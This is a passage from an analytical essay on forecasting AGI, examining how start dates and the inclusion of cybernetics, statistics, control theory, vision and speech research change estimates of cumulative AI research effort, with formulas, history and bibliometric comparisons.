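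In the 1970s, neural network researchers worked mostly outside the main centres of AI, often in neuroscience or psychology. Olazaran found this much more true of the United States than of Europe. The American mathematician Stephen Grossberg modelled learning and perception in the brain. In Finland, Teuvo Kohonen studied networks that store associations and organise themselves without labelled examples. Shun'ichi Amari in Tokyo worked out much of the mathematics of learning in networks. In 1980, the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a layered network for recognising handwritten characters. Its design resembles that of later image-recognition networks. The paper appeared in the journal *Biological Cybernetics*, whose title kept the old label.

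Neural network research revived in the 1980s. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network based on an analogy with statistical physics, and in 1985 David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski showed how a related network could learn with more than one layer. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams removed the main practical objection from 1969 by popularising backpropagation, which has earlier roots in control theory.

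The table applies the three tests to each group.

| Group | Label test | Aim test | Contribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch and Pitts, 1943 | No: the term did not exist | Partly: they mainly wanted to explain the brain | Yes: later networks use descendants of their neuron |
| Ashby and Grey Walter | No: they worked under the name of cybernetics | Mostly yes, though their machines were very simple | Weak: modern systems do not depend on their devices |
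| Rosenblatt's group | Disputed: its symbolic rivals came to control the label | Yes: they wanted machines that perceive and learn | Yes |
| Widrow's group after the mid-1960s | No: it was signal processing | No: they wanted better filters | Partly: modern training also adjusts weights to reduce error |
| Stanford Research Institute after the mid-1960s | Yes | Mostly yes: its robot combined several abilities | Partly: its search methods became standard, but are not central to language models |
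| Grossberg, Kohonen, Amari and Fukushima in the 1970s | Mostly no | Partly: some modelled the brain, others built pattern recognisers | Yes as a field, though some lines mattered much more than others |
| The 1980s revival | Increasingly yes | Partly: many wanted to model human thought | Yes |

The label test makes neural network research seem to disappear around 1970 and return in the late 1980s. Some researchers did leave the field, but others only changed departments or journals.

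The contribution test has the opposite weakness, because its result for this work came so late. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos note in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022) that many of the main ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but that researchers could not use them at scale until the 2010s. A forecaster who applied the test in 1975 would probably have judged the perceptron a dead end.

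No reliable headcount exists for the two camps, but Cardon and colleagues counted each camp's publications by searching the Web of Science database in February 2018. Terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "artificial neural network" returned 106,278 publications, while symbolic terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "logic programming" returned 65,522. These totals include publications from the deep learning boom, so their ratio of 1.6 to 1 is not evidence of the balance between the camps in 1975.

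Their chart over time is more useful here. It compares how many publications from each side were cited in each period. Neural network work was more prominent in the 1950s and early 1960s, but it was cited much less often than symbolic work during the 1970s and 1980s. Citations measure influence rather than effort, since an isolated group can work for years without attracting any. The database search can also miss such a group altogether. None of the search terms appears in the title of the 1943 paper, "A logical calculus of the ideas immanent in nervous activity", or in the word "neocognitron".

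For a separate analysis in the same study, Cardon and colleagues searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 27,656 publications, about a quarter as many as in the neural network collection and less than half as many as in the symbolic one. Many papers in both traditions evidently named their method but not the field, so a search for the field's name alone misses them.

### What other start dates do to the forecast

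When each trial is a calendar year, the effect of the start date is easy to calculate. Suppose that the first-trial probability is 1/N, there is one virtual success, and n trials have failed. The chance that the next trial succeeds is then 1/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next k trials, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success is

k / (N + n + k − 1).

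With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a start date of 1956, there are 64 failures by 2020 and 16 more trials by 2036. The formula gives 16/179, or 8.9%. Starting in 1945 adds 11 failures and lowers the result to 8.4%. Starting in 2000 leaves only 20 failures and raises it to 12%.

Davidson also considers 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, and 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. These are his results for the chance of AGI by 2036:

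| Start date | First-trial probability of 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| 1650 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 1945 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 11% |
| 1956 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 2000 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 12% | 19% |

The start date matters less when the first-trial probability is low. Someone who already expected AGI to take a thousand years learns little from a few more decades of failure.

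Davidson did not calculate a forecast for a start in 1943, the year of McCulloch and Pitts's paper, but the same formula gives 8.3% for a first-trial probability of 1/100. Including all of cybernetics therefore lowers the forecast by about 0.6 percentage points. With his central value of 1/300, it falls from 4.2% to 4.1%. These differences are probably too large, because Davidson defines a trial as a year of sustained research on AI, and the part-time work of the 1940s may not count as a full trial each year.

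The figures for 5000 BC are misleading for a similar reason, since they assign a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AGI as a year in the twentieth century, although technology now advances much faster. Davidson corrects for this by giving earlier years less weight. He tries three measures: world population, the percentage growth of the world economy, and the percentage growth of income per person in France, a proxy for technological progress at the frontier. He chose France partly because it has good data and was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times.

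For each measure, he sets the average weight of a year between 1956 and 2020 at one trial. He then adds up the weights of the years between 5000 BC and 1956. Population gives 168 trials, economic growth gives 220, and French income gives 139, compared with almost 7,000 if every year counts equally. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 4.6%, 4.0% and 5.0% respectively. These chances are about half the 8.9% from a 1956 start, but far above the 0.22% from weighting every year equally.

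Population is the easiest measure to estimate but the least closely related to technological progress, while French income is more relevant but harder to measure in ancient times. The measures give similar answers, which is reassuring, but none of them measures attempts to build AGI. A medieval improvement in ploughing raised income without testing any idea about intelligence, so even 139 trials seems high under the aim test.

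### Earlier failures and a lower first-trial probability

A forecaster can also account for early failures by lowering the first-trial probability instead of moving the start date. The two methods are mathematically equivalent. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/100 corresponds to 99 virtual failures. If 139 real trials then fail before 1956, the total is 238 failures, and the chance of success on the next trial is 1/239. A forecaster who starts in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/239 also has 238 failures, all of them virtual. From then on, both forecasters will give the same probability, because the formula uses only the total of virtual and real failures.

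The equivalence also holds for other numbers of virtual successes, but the size of the adjustment changes. With half a virtual success, each failure counts double, so the same 139 failures would reduce a probability of 1/100 to 1/378.

Doing both would count the same failures twice. Suppose a forecaster lowers the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/239 because nobody had built a thinking machine by 1956, then also moves the start date back to 5000 BC and adds the 139 weighted trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 5.0% to 3.5%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new.

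In practice, the mistake is likely to be less obvious. Someone may choose a cautious first-trial probability because thinkers since Leibniz had hoped to reduce reasoning to calculation, and later move the start date earlier to be fair to the cyberneticians. To avoid this, the forecaster should choose the date first and then ask what a well-informed person could have believed then. Failures before that date can influence the first-trial probability, but later ones can count only as trials.

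The start dates for AI and the comparison cases should follow the same rule. If the start date for each achievement on Davidson's list is when a serious field formed, the start date for AI should not be when someone first imagined a thinking machine. Otherwise AI will seem to have been failing for longer than the other fields, only because its start date was set differently.

A later start date raises the same issue in reverse. If 1/100 was a reasonable first-trial probability in 1956, it should have fallen to 1/144 by 2000, after 44 years of failure. A forecaster who starts in 2000 with 1/144 gets 8.9%, the same as if they had started in 1956. They get the 12% in the table only if they start in 2000 with the original 1/100, which ignores the failures between 1956 and 2000.

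The argument for doing that is about hardware. Davidson counts brain-like computing power as affordable from the first year when $1 billion could buy machines capable of 10¹⁵ calculations per second. If AGI needs roughly that much, earlier researchers had almost no chance of building it, however good their ideas were. Davidson gives this argument some credit. His central forecast puts 15% of the weight on a start in 2000 and 85% on 1956, and his high-end forecast puts 80% on 2000.

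A forecaster who ignores cybernetics because its researchers lacked adequate computers should also ask whether the computers of 1956 were adequate. If they were not, the same reasoning removes the perceptron, expert systems and most of symbolic AI from the record of failures. A forecaster who finds that too drastic can divide the weight between start dates, as Davidson does, or count each earlier year as a fraction of a trial.

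## Apportioning statistics and control theory

Cybernetics was so small that including all of it would hardly change a modern total. Statistics and control theory (the mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, towards a desired state) are harder to apportion. Both had their own aims and many researchers before 1956, and both supplied methods that AI systems now use. Only a count of inputs needs to include them, and the forecaster then has to choose what share of each field to count, based on what AI took from it.

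### What AI took from statistics

To train a neural network, researchers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and adjust the weights to make it smaller. People were doing this with simpler formulas long before computers existed. In 1805 the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre, who was working on the orbits of comets, published the method of least squares. Suppose someone wants to predict house prices from floor area and age. The prediction is a weighted sum of the two, and the method picks the weights that minimise

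Σ (actual price − predicted price)²

where the sum runs over all the houses in the data. The neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, calls this the first neural network, because a network with one layer of weights and no threshold does exactly the same calculation. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025), a set of lecture notes on AI, also runs from linear models to deep learning.

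Logistic regression adapts this idea to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers. It turns the weighted sum, z, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Language models are trained with the same loss, but they have tens of thousands of possible outcomes instead of two, one for each word or piece of a word that might come next.

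No formula gives the best weights for a large network, so training has to approach them gradually. In 1951 the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published stochastic approximation, a way to do this with noisy measurements. For example, an experimenter might want to find the dose of a drug at which half of patients respond. The experimenter gives one patient a dose, then lowers it for the next patient if the first responds and raises it if not. If the steps shrink in the right way, such as in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the dose settles on the right value. These steps add up to infinity, so the search can always get far enough, but their squares have a finite sum, so the random errors eventually cancel out.

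Training a network by stochastic gradient descent follows the same procedure. The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest. Calculating it from all the training data would take too long, so the program gets a noisy measurement of it from a small random batch, then changes the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Amari proposed training networks with several layers this way in 1967.

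The mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead studied when a rule that fits the training examples will also work on new ones. This depends on the capacity of the family of rules, meaning the largest number of points that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines on a page have a capacity of three, because they can separate three points that aren't in a row in all eight ways, but can't do this for any four points. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap between the error rates on training and new examples is at most about √(h/n), where h is the capacity and n is the number of training examples.

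This theory led to support vector machines, which were among the leading methods of machine learning around 2000, but it matters less to current systems. Many neural networks have far more weights than the theory seems to allow and still work well on new examples. In 1986, Terrence Sejnowski had a network that learned to pronounce English text, and people told him that with 18,629 weights it would only memorise its training examples. Vapnik worked on the theory at an institute of control sciences in Moscow, so it isn't obvious whether statistics or control theory should get the credit.

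### What AI took from control theory

In the 1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way of making a series of decisions by working backwards from the end. For a driver who wants the shortest route to the coast, each town has a value, which is the shortest remaining distance. The towns next to the coast are easy to work out. For any other town,

value of this town = the smallest, over all roads out of it, of (length of the road + value of the next town).

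This is a simple case of the Bellman equation. It replaces a search through every complete route with one small comparison per town. But the method needs a full map, and the number of situations to compare grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, a problem Bellman named the curse of dimensionality.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the Bellman equation from control theory but doesn't need a model of what each action leads to. The program keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation. After acting, it adds the reward it received to its highest estimate for any action in the new situation, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The proof that these estimates settle on the right values uses stochastic approximation, which comes from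 statistics, so Q-learning draws on both fields.

Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to a conference of control engineers as a direct approach to adaptive optimal control, which means controlling a system as well as possible while still learning how it behaves. Although optimal control and reinforcement learning solve closely related problems, counting all of optimal control as reinforcement learning seems too generous for a measure of research effort. The usual control methods require a complete description of the system, and much of what reinforcement learning added was a way to do without one. Reinforcement learning also draws on the psychology of how animals learn by trial and error, a line of work that developed mostly separately from optimal control until the late 1980s. *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019) still describes stochastic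 optimal control and reinforcement learning as distinct communities.

Control theorists also had most of backpropagation by the early 1960s. Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 wanted to find the best way to steer a vehicle, such as a rocket, over a whole flight. Their method starts with a guess at the controls for each moment and calculates where the rocket ends up. It then works backwards from the end to find how much a small change in the rocket's position and speed at each moment would change the result. This shows which way to adjust the control at each moment, and the calculation repeats with the improved controls. If each moment becomes a layer of a network and the controls become its weights, this is very close to backpropagation. An earlier survey by Schmidhuber, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), credits Stuart Dreyfus with a simpler derivation in 1962 that needed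 only the chain rule of calculus.

The 1960s methods passed information only from each stage to the one before it. According to Schmidhuber, they did not handle links that skip stages, or save work when most possible connections are missing. In 1970, the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published a general and efficient version in his master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in long calculations.

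But AI may not have got backpropagation from any of these people. According to the online history *Backstory of Backpropagation*, David Rumelhart reached it in 1982 by trying to extend Widrow and Hoff's learning rule to more than one layer. Rumelhart later said that he and his colleagues had not known of any precursors, and he counted the control engineers' work of the 1960s as one of several independent discoveries. *Backstory of Backpropagation* also reports finding almost no citations of Linnainmaa's thesis before the 2010s.

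This weakens the case for including control theory. The contribution test requires that AI depended on Kelley's work, and it did not if Rumelhart would have found the method anyway. Dynamic programming is the better evidence, because researchers such as Watkins took it directly from control theory and built on it.

### How much of these fields to include

Schmidhuber makes the broadest case for inclusion. He argues that modern AI is closer to cybernetics than to most of what people have called AI since 1956, and he traces it back through least squares to the chain rule, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. He acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, since his history features his own team prominently, but that doesn't affect the mathematics he attributes to Legendre or Robbins. The statistician Michael Jordan argued similarly in a 2018 essay that Wiener's programme has come to dominate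 the field under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence", and that statistics and control theory supplied many of the ideas behind recent progress.

However, most statisticians worked on agriculture, medicine, industry or government surveys, and most control theorists on aircraft, weapons and factories. They would have done nearly all of this work even if nobody had ever tried to build an intelligent machine. AI never used most of their results, which matters in a count of inputs even though their motives don't. For example, AI needed the method of least squares that Legendre published, but not two centuries of research on crop trials.

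This objection is right about the size of the share, but it doesn't justify leaving the fields out. A forecaster can account for it by including some topics and excluding others. All research on stochastic approximation would count, including papers that led nowhere, while research on household survey design would not.

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman described how greatly most statisticians' approach differed from machine learning. He distinguished two cultures. People in the first assume that a particular random process produced the data, and estimate its parameters to explain what is going on. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, many of whose members worked in other fields.

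One of Breiman's consulting projects shows the difference. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to use the measured masses of a compound's fragments to tell whether it contained chlorine. Breiman first tried standard statistical methods, which were hard to adapt because the number of measurements varied from one compound to the next. He then built a decision tree, a program that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, drawn from 1,500 that he and his colleagues had devised. It was right 95% of the time. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked what the model for the data was.

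Breiman wrote that such prediction methods had developed rapidly since the mid-1980s, mostly among young computer scientists outside statistics. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, agrees that the computer scientists of the 1990s largely ignored traditional statistics. So, at least for that period, a forecaster who includes every statistician would mostly add people who had little contact with machine learning. The fields have since moved closer together, and a later response to Breiman with the same main title, *Statistical Modeling*, describes the boundary between the cultures as very blurry.

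### Three ways to estimate the share

A forecaster could start with the references in AI papers, which record some of what their authors read. *We are Who We Cite* (2023), a study of research on language processing, found that mathematics received 35% of the references that papers on machine learning for language made to fields outside computer science. This is a share of AI's references, but the forecaster needs the share of the other field's work that AI used, so the figure doesn't justify including 35% of mathematics. To get that share for statistics, they would have to count the different statistics papers that AI papers cite and divide by the total number of statistics papers.

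Even this proportion would be unreliable, because references are concentrated on a few papers. Wang, Tong and Wang (2021), in *Statistics in everyone's backyard*, traced citations to 9,338 papers from five leading statistics journals between 1995 and 2018. In one journal, four papers had received 49.5% of the citations. Old methods, by contrast, are undercounted, since hardly anyone who uses least squares cites Legendre. The result also depends on how a database classifies statistics. *The rise and rise of interdisciplinary research* (2019) found that the areas of mathematics computer scientists cite most include combinatorics and numerical analysis as well as probability, so a figure for mathematics as a whole covers much more than statistics.

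Some studies adjust for field size. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides the observed number of citations from one field to another by the number expected if papers cited each other at random. If AI had 10% of all papers and statistics had 5%, random citing would send 0.5% of all citations from AI to statistics. An observed 1.5% would give a ratio of 3. The ratio is useful for comparing control theory with, say, marine biology, but it measures how close two fields are, so it can't be used to apportion researcher-years.

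Another way to apportion these fields is to count the papers or authors that belong to both. This is fairly easy to do with databases, and it shows how much the fields are working together at a given time. But it misses anything that AI researchers learned from a textbook, including most of what they took from Robbins and Monro. Overlap can also reflect influence in the other direction, as when a statistician uses a neural network to analyse medical scans. And shared authors are often in the AI count already. Sinick and his co-author had this problem within computer science, where AI had 16% of all listed authors, or 39% with machine learning and the other related headings, but the larger figure counts some people more than once.

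The remaining option is to ask experts. They can take account of methods that nobody cites any more, but their answers depend heavily on the question. Breiman, in an essay criticising his own profession, estimated that 2% of statisticians worked in the style of machine learning. That figure is a poor guide to how much of statistics machine learning used, since logistic regression belongs to the other 98%. Schmidhuber would presumably choose a much higher figure. Experts would be more useful for judging samples of papers from each decade.

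None of these methods is precise enough to distinguish 3% from 6%. Most topics in statistics and control theory have so little to do with AI that a share between 1% and 10% seems reasonable, and 100% is useful mainly as an upper limit.

### Statistics at 1%, 10% and 100%

To apply a share, the forecaster also needs the size of the field. Wang and colleagues provide a minimum for statistics. Their data include 83,503 papers from statistics and nearby areas of mathematics that either appeared in the five journals or cited papers that did. This leaves out everything before 1995 and any later paper outside those journals that cited none of their 9,338 papers. The maximum is the 6,142,561 papers from the whole of mathematics in the database behind *We are Who We Cite*. The middle column of the table is based on a guess that statistics makes up a tenth of mathematics.

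If each paper represents one researcher-year, which is also an assumption, statistics adds the following number of researcher-years:

| Share included | Minimum size | Assumed middle size | Maximum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 835 | 6,100 | 61,000 |
| 10% | 8,350 | 61,000 | 614,000 |
| 100% | 83,500 | 614,000 | 6.1 million |

Adding these figures to niplav's mean estimate of 1.7 million researcher-years for AI itself gives totals from 1.70 million to 7.8 million. Nearly all of that range comes from including 100% of a very large field. If the share is 10% or less, the total is at most 2.3 million, or below 1.8 million using the middle size for the field. A forecaster could repeat the calculation for control theory using the papers in its main journals.

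### Why the early stock changes most

Statistics has a much larger effect on the early stock, because it was already a sizeable field in 1956, when AI had hardly begun, and has grown more slowly since. Sinick and his co-author found that AI publications more than doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995 (at least 15% a year), then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010 (about 8% a year). The number of researchers of all kinds in the mostly rich OECD countries grew by only 3.3% a year between 1995 and 2005. Four of the five statistics journals in Wang and colleagues' study published no more papers a year at the end of the study period than at the beginning. This is weak evidence about the field, since it can also grow by adding new journals.

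Suppose statistics had accumulated 614,000 researcher-years by 2023, the middle figure, and had always grown by 3.3% a year. About 11% of that work, or 70,000 researcher-years, would predate 1956. Suppose also that AI had an early stock of 1,000 researcher-years. The next table shows the effect of each share.

| Share of statistics included | Early stock in 1956 | Total in 2023 | Growth since 1956 |
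|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.70 million | 1,700-fold |
| 1% | 1,700 | 1.71 million | 1,000-fold |
| 10% | 8,000 | 1.76 million | 220-fold |
| 100% | 71,000 | 2.31 million | 33-fold |

Including 1% of statistics raises the total by less than half a percent but reduces the growth since 1956 by about 40%. Including 10% raises the total by 4% and reduces the growth by almost 90%. Percentage trials depend on this growth ratio, so a forecaster who uses them can't ignore statistics merely because it adds little to the total.

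The growth estimate also depends on how fast statistics is assumed to have grown. The historian Derek de Solla Price found that the number of scientists tended to double about every 15 years. If statistics grew at that rate, only 28,000 of its researcher-years would date from before 1956, and a 10% share would give 460-fold growth instead of 220-fold. But the share may need to be higher for the early years. Least squares and stochastic approximation both date from before Dartmouth, and much of the later research that Breiman complained about had no use in AI.

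More of the relevant work in control theory came after the start date. Bellman's book on dynamic programming appeared in 1957, and Kelley and Bryson published their methods in the early 1960s. A forecaster who uses a separate share for each decade might therefore include very little control theory before 1956 and more in the following ten years. That would barely change the early stock, but it would add a lot to the cumulative effort of the 1960s, when AI had few researchers of its own.

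Including slow-growing fields also lowers the current growth rate, though by less. If AI's cumulative effort is growing by 11% a year, Davidson's central figure for the field, adding 10% of statistics at the middle size lowers the combined rate to 10.7%, and adding all of it lowers the rate to 9.0%.

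## Computer vision, speech recognition and the categories used to count papers

AI research used only a small part of statistics, but it drew heavily on computer vision and speech recognition. Nearly all research in those two fields also took place after 1956, so including them can double the total effort while barely changing the early stock. That doubling would add about 70 trials for a forecaster who uses percentage trials. But researchers in both fields moved in and out of AI over the years, so including or excluding either field for the whole period would be wrong for part of its history.

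### From electrical engineering to deep learning

Computer vision is the attempt to make computers identify what is in a picture. Some of it began in AI laboratories. In 1963 Lawrence Roberts, a student at MIT, described a program that turned a photograph of blocks into a line drawing and then worked out which solid shapes could have produced it. Three years later Papert asked a group of MIT students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer, a goal that proved far too optimistic. These researchers wanted machines that could perceive their surroundings.

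Engineers in image processing mostly wanted better pictures. In 1964 a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a computer to correct distortions in photographs of the Moon from the Ranger 7 probe, and other engineers later improved medical scans and satellite images. They shared techniques, such as ways of finding edges, and eventually meetings with the AI laboratories. In 1983 a conference on "pattern recognition and image processing" was renamed to cover "computer vision and pattern recognition", but the research did not suddenly change.

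Speech recognition grew largely out of electrical engineering. In 1952 engineers at Bell Laboratories built a machine that recognised digits spoken by one person. AI laboratories began working on it in the 1970s, when the US Defense Department paid Carnegie Mellon University and others to write programs that understood speech. Several of these programs relied on hand-written knowledge about sounds, grammar and the topic of conversation.

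Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist who joined IBM in 1972, led a group that replaced most of the linguistic rules with statistical models. Given a recording A, their program looked for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

P(W) × P(A | W).

P(A | W) is the probability of those sounds if someone says those words, and P(W) is the probability that someone says them at all. Suppose a recording from a café fits "I scream" slightly better than "ice cream", by a ratio of 3 to 2. If customers say "ice cream" 50 times as often, the program chooses "ice cream" by a ratio of 100 to 3. The IBM group estimated P(W) by counting how often each word followed the two before it in a large collection of text. Today's language models also estimate the probability of the next word, but they do it with neural networks and use far more of the preceding text.

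Deep learning later had its first convincing successes in these two fields. Between about 2009 and 2012, researchers in Toronto and at Microsoft, Google and IBM showed that deep networks recognised speech better than the older statistical models of sound. In 2012 a network from Toronto won a photo-labelling contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In 2015 vision researchers at Microsoft made very deep image networks trainable by adding connections that skip layers, and today's language models use the same kind of connection.

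The table applies the three tests by period.

| Work | Label test | Aim test | Contribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision in AI laboratories, 1960s to 1980s | Yes | Mostly yes: perception was part of a general machine | Yes as a field, though later systems use few of its programs |
| Image processing, 1960s to 1980s | No | No: engineers wanted clearer pictures | Partly: vision took over some of its methods |
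| Vision, 1990s to 2011 | Depends on the database | Mostly no: most projects had one narrow task | Yes: it supplied the image collections and contests that neural networks needed |
| Vision since 2012 | Mostly yes | Partly: some of it takes place at companies trying to build AGI | Yes |
| Rule-based speech understanding, 1970s | Yes | Partly: the programs had to understand as well as transcribe | Weak |
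| Statistical speech recognition, 1972 to about 2009 | Mostly no: it belonged to electrical engineering | No: IBM wanted a machine that took dictation | Yes: language models descend from it |
| Speech recognition since about 2009 | Mostly yes | Mostly no | Yes |

The label test therefore includes the 1970s speech programs that led nowhere but excludes Jelinek's. A count of inputs includes all research in computer vision and speech recognition from the 1960s onwards, even on methods that neural networks replaced, except that image processing counts only in part. A count of failed attempts excludes most of the vision research between the 1980s and 2012 and most of the speech research.

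### How a database heading settles the question

Few people who count AI papers make these choices period by period. People usually take a figure from a database whose designers have already decided whether vision and speech count as AI. In Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, Max Roser writes that the number of AI publications has doubled in a decade. The article doesn't define an AI publication, so readers can't tell from it whether the count includes papers on face recognition.

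Sinick and his co-author, Luke Muehlhauser, at least made the choice visible in their early attempt at a count. They reported each measure as a percentage of the computer science figure, once for the AI heading in Microsoft's index alone and once with the three related headings (machine learning, vision and language) added.

| Measure | AI heading alone | With the three related headings |
|---|---|---|
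| Journals | 8% | 13% |
| Leading conferences | 10% | 16% |
| Publications, 2005 to 2010 | 10% | 20% |
| Authors | 16% | 39% |
| Organisations | 63% | 192% |

The last row can't be a true share, since it is above 100%. A university counts once under each heading where it has papers, however many it has there, so one with papers under all four headings counts four times in the sum. Double counting also inflates the 39% for authors, so the real share is between 16% and 39%. It inflates the share for publications too, but less.

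Sinick and Muehlhauser preferred ratios to totals because errors from missing papers largely cancel in a ratio. If a database misses a third of all computer science papers, it probably misses about a third of AI papers too. But a forecaster who needs researcher-years has to multiply the ratio by the size of computer science, which brings the error back.

The percentages for publications were roughly the same in each five-year period from 1990 to 2010, so the choice of headings doubles the number of papers counted in those decades but has little effect on how fast that number grew.

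### Four ways to select AI papers

A forecaster who doesn't want to inherit someone else's boundary can select papers by subject category, keyword, trained classifier or citation link.

Subject categories are the easiest to use because authors or editors have already sorted the papers. Klinger and colleagues began with them in their study of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Authors assign each arXiv paper to one or more categories. The study treated four as the core of AI: artificial intelligence, neural and evolutionary computing, and two categories for machine learning, one under computer science and one under statistics. The core left out computer vision and language processing, which have their own categories. It contained just under 89,000 different papers, or 139,000 if a paper is counted once for each core category it is in.

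Counting papers by category misses relevant work that authors file under other categories. Klinger and colleagues noticed that topics typical of the neural computing category had shrunk as a share of AI research since 2010, while neural networks were becoming dominant in the field. They suggest that researchers developed many of the new techniques in vision and language instead. If so, a count that excludes vision as a mere application of AI would miss part of the research on neural networks themselves.

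To recover such papers, Klinger and colleagues turned to keywords. Choosing the words by hand would have favoured approaches they already knew, so they derived them from the core categories. For each category they took the 20 terms that were most over-represented there compared with arXiv as a whole, and added others that appear in similar contexts. They then counted these terms in the abstracts of papers outside the category, and admitted a paper if its count was above

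k = ½ × (mean outside + F × standard deviation outside + mean inside).

A higher F makes the rule stricter. The average count was 1.4 inside the artificial intelligence category and 0.1 outside it. If the standard deviation outside were 0.5 (an invented figure), the threshold would be 1.0 with F at 1 and 1.25 with F at 2. Klinger and colleagues chose F by looking at the papers each value let in. They needed the higher value for this category because its vocabulary includes words such as "agent", "belief" and "decision", and a lower one let in economics papers about actors and their preferences.

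Even then the search missed some of the borderline work. As a check, Klinger and colleagues took a sample of 10,000 papers from their collection and looked up which other arXiv papers had cited them. Most of the citing papers were already in the collection, but papers on vision and language were over-represented among those that weren't.

In the final collection, 94% of the AI papers date from after 2012. Some of the growth in paper numbers must come from researchers starting to post their work on arXiv, so it is a poor measure of how fast research effort grew.

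A trained classifier learns from examples of papers that are and aren't about AI. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepDiveAI*, built one to search 92 million records. They trained it on 22,000 papers from three machine learning conferences, as examples of AI, and 22,000 from fields such as agriculture, nursing and dentistry, for contrast. It correctly classified about 98.6% of further papers from these sources, but only 70% of 1,963 papers from computing journals that experts had sorted by hand. Machine learning is easy to tell from dentistry, and such examples contain little information about where to draw the line between AI and neighbouring fields.

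This first pass produced 9.5 million candidates. Zhou and colleagues then used a large language model to label a tenth of them, and trained a better classifier on those labels, which cut the collection to 4.4 million papers from 1956 to 2023. In the expert test, the new classifier recognised 99% of the AI papers but also accepted 63% of the others, so about 23% of the papers it accepted were not about AI. Zhou and colleagues describe it as having few false positives, but their own results show many false positives and few false negatives.

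Citation links can find papers that never use AI vocabulary, but a single citation is weak evidence that a paper is AI research. When Klinger and colleagues followed the references in their AI papers, they found research on galaxies, gravitational waves and quantum states, so they required more than one link when they used citations to test their results. The method also depends on how the starting papers were chosen, and it undercounts the newest work, which few people have had time to cite.

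### Four counts of the same patents

The choice between these methods would matter less if they gave similar results. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) tested this by comparing four methods of identifying AI patents among US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. Patents measure invention rather than research effort, but selecting AI patents poses the same problem as selecting AI papers. One of the four methods came from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and another from the US Patent and Trademark Office.

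| Method | What makes a patent count as AI | Patents | Growth in the last few years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Its text contains a term from a list covering symbolic systems, learning and robotics | 67,187 | Speeding up |
| WIPO | It has certain patent codes, keywords or combinations of the two | 158,652 | Speeding up |
| Citation links | It cites at least one paper in a database's AI category | 178,004 | Slowing down |
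| US patent office | A trained classifier assigns it to one of eight branches of AI | 595,047 | Slowing down |

The largest count is almost nine times the smallest. Together the four methods identified 735,565 different patents, but all four agreed on only 10,859. Hötte and colleagues report this overlap as 1.36%, but their totals give 1.48%. The overlap could not have exceeded 9%, because the keyword set is so small, but even within that set, all four methods agreed on only 16% of the patents.

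The patent office's method is the broadest, but it leaves out about 140,000 patents that at least one other method counted as AI. A forecaster therefore can't treat the four counts as nested sets, with each broader count containing all the narrower ones.

The definitions explain some of the disagreement. The patent office's eight branches include vision, speech, planning and control, and AI hardware, so its classifier counts several disputed fields as AI. Citation links can find only patents that cite scientific papers, which about a third of US patents did in 2019. The keyword list contains many terms connected with deep learning, and Hötte and colleagues think this may be why its count rises so steeply at the end. They didn't try to establish which method was most accurate, so it isn't clear how much of the patent office's total reflects a wide definition and how much reflects errors.

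The long-run growth rates are closer than the totals. Averaged over the whole period, annual growth was 16% with keywords, 15% with citation links, 14% with WIPO's method and 13% with the patent office's. Over 29 years, though, steady growth of 16% multiplies a quantity by 74, while 13% multiplies it by 35. Someone extrapolating the recent trend would also get opposite impressions from different methods. Hötte and colleagues recommend using several methods, which seems right for counting papers too.

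### The AI Index and its changing totals

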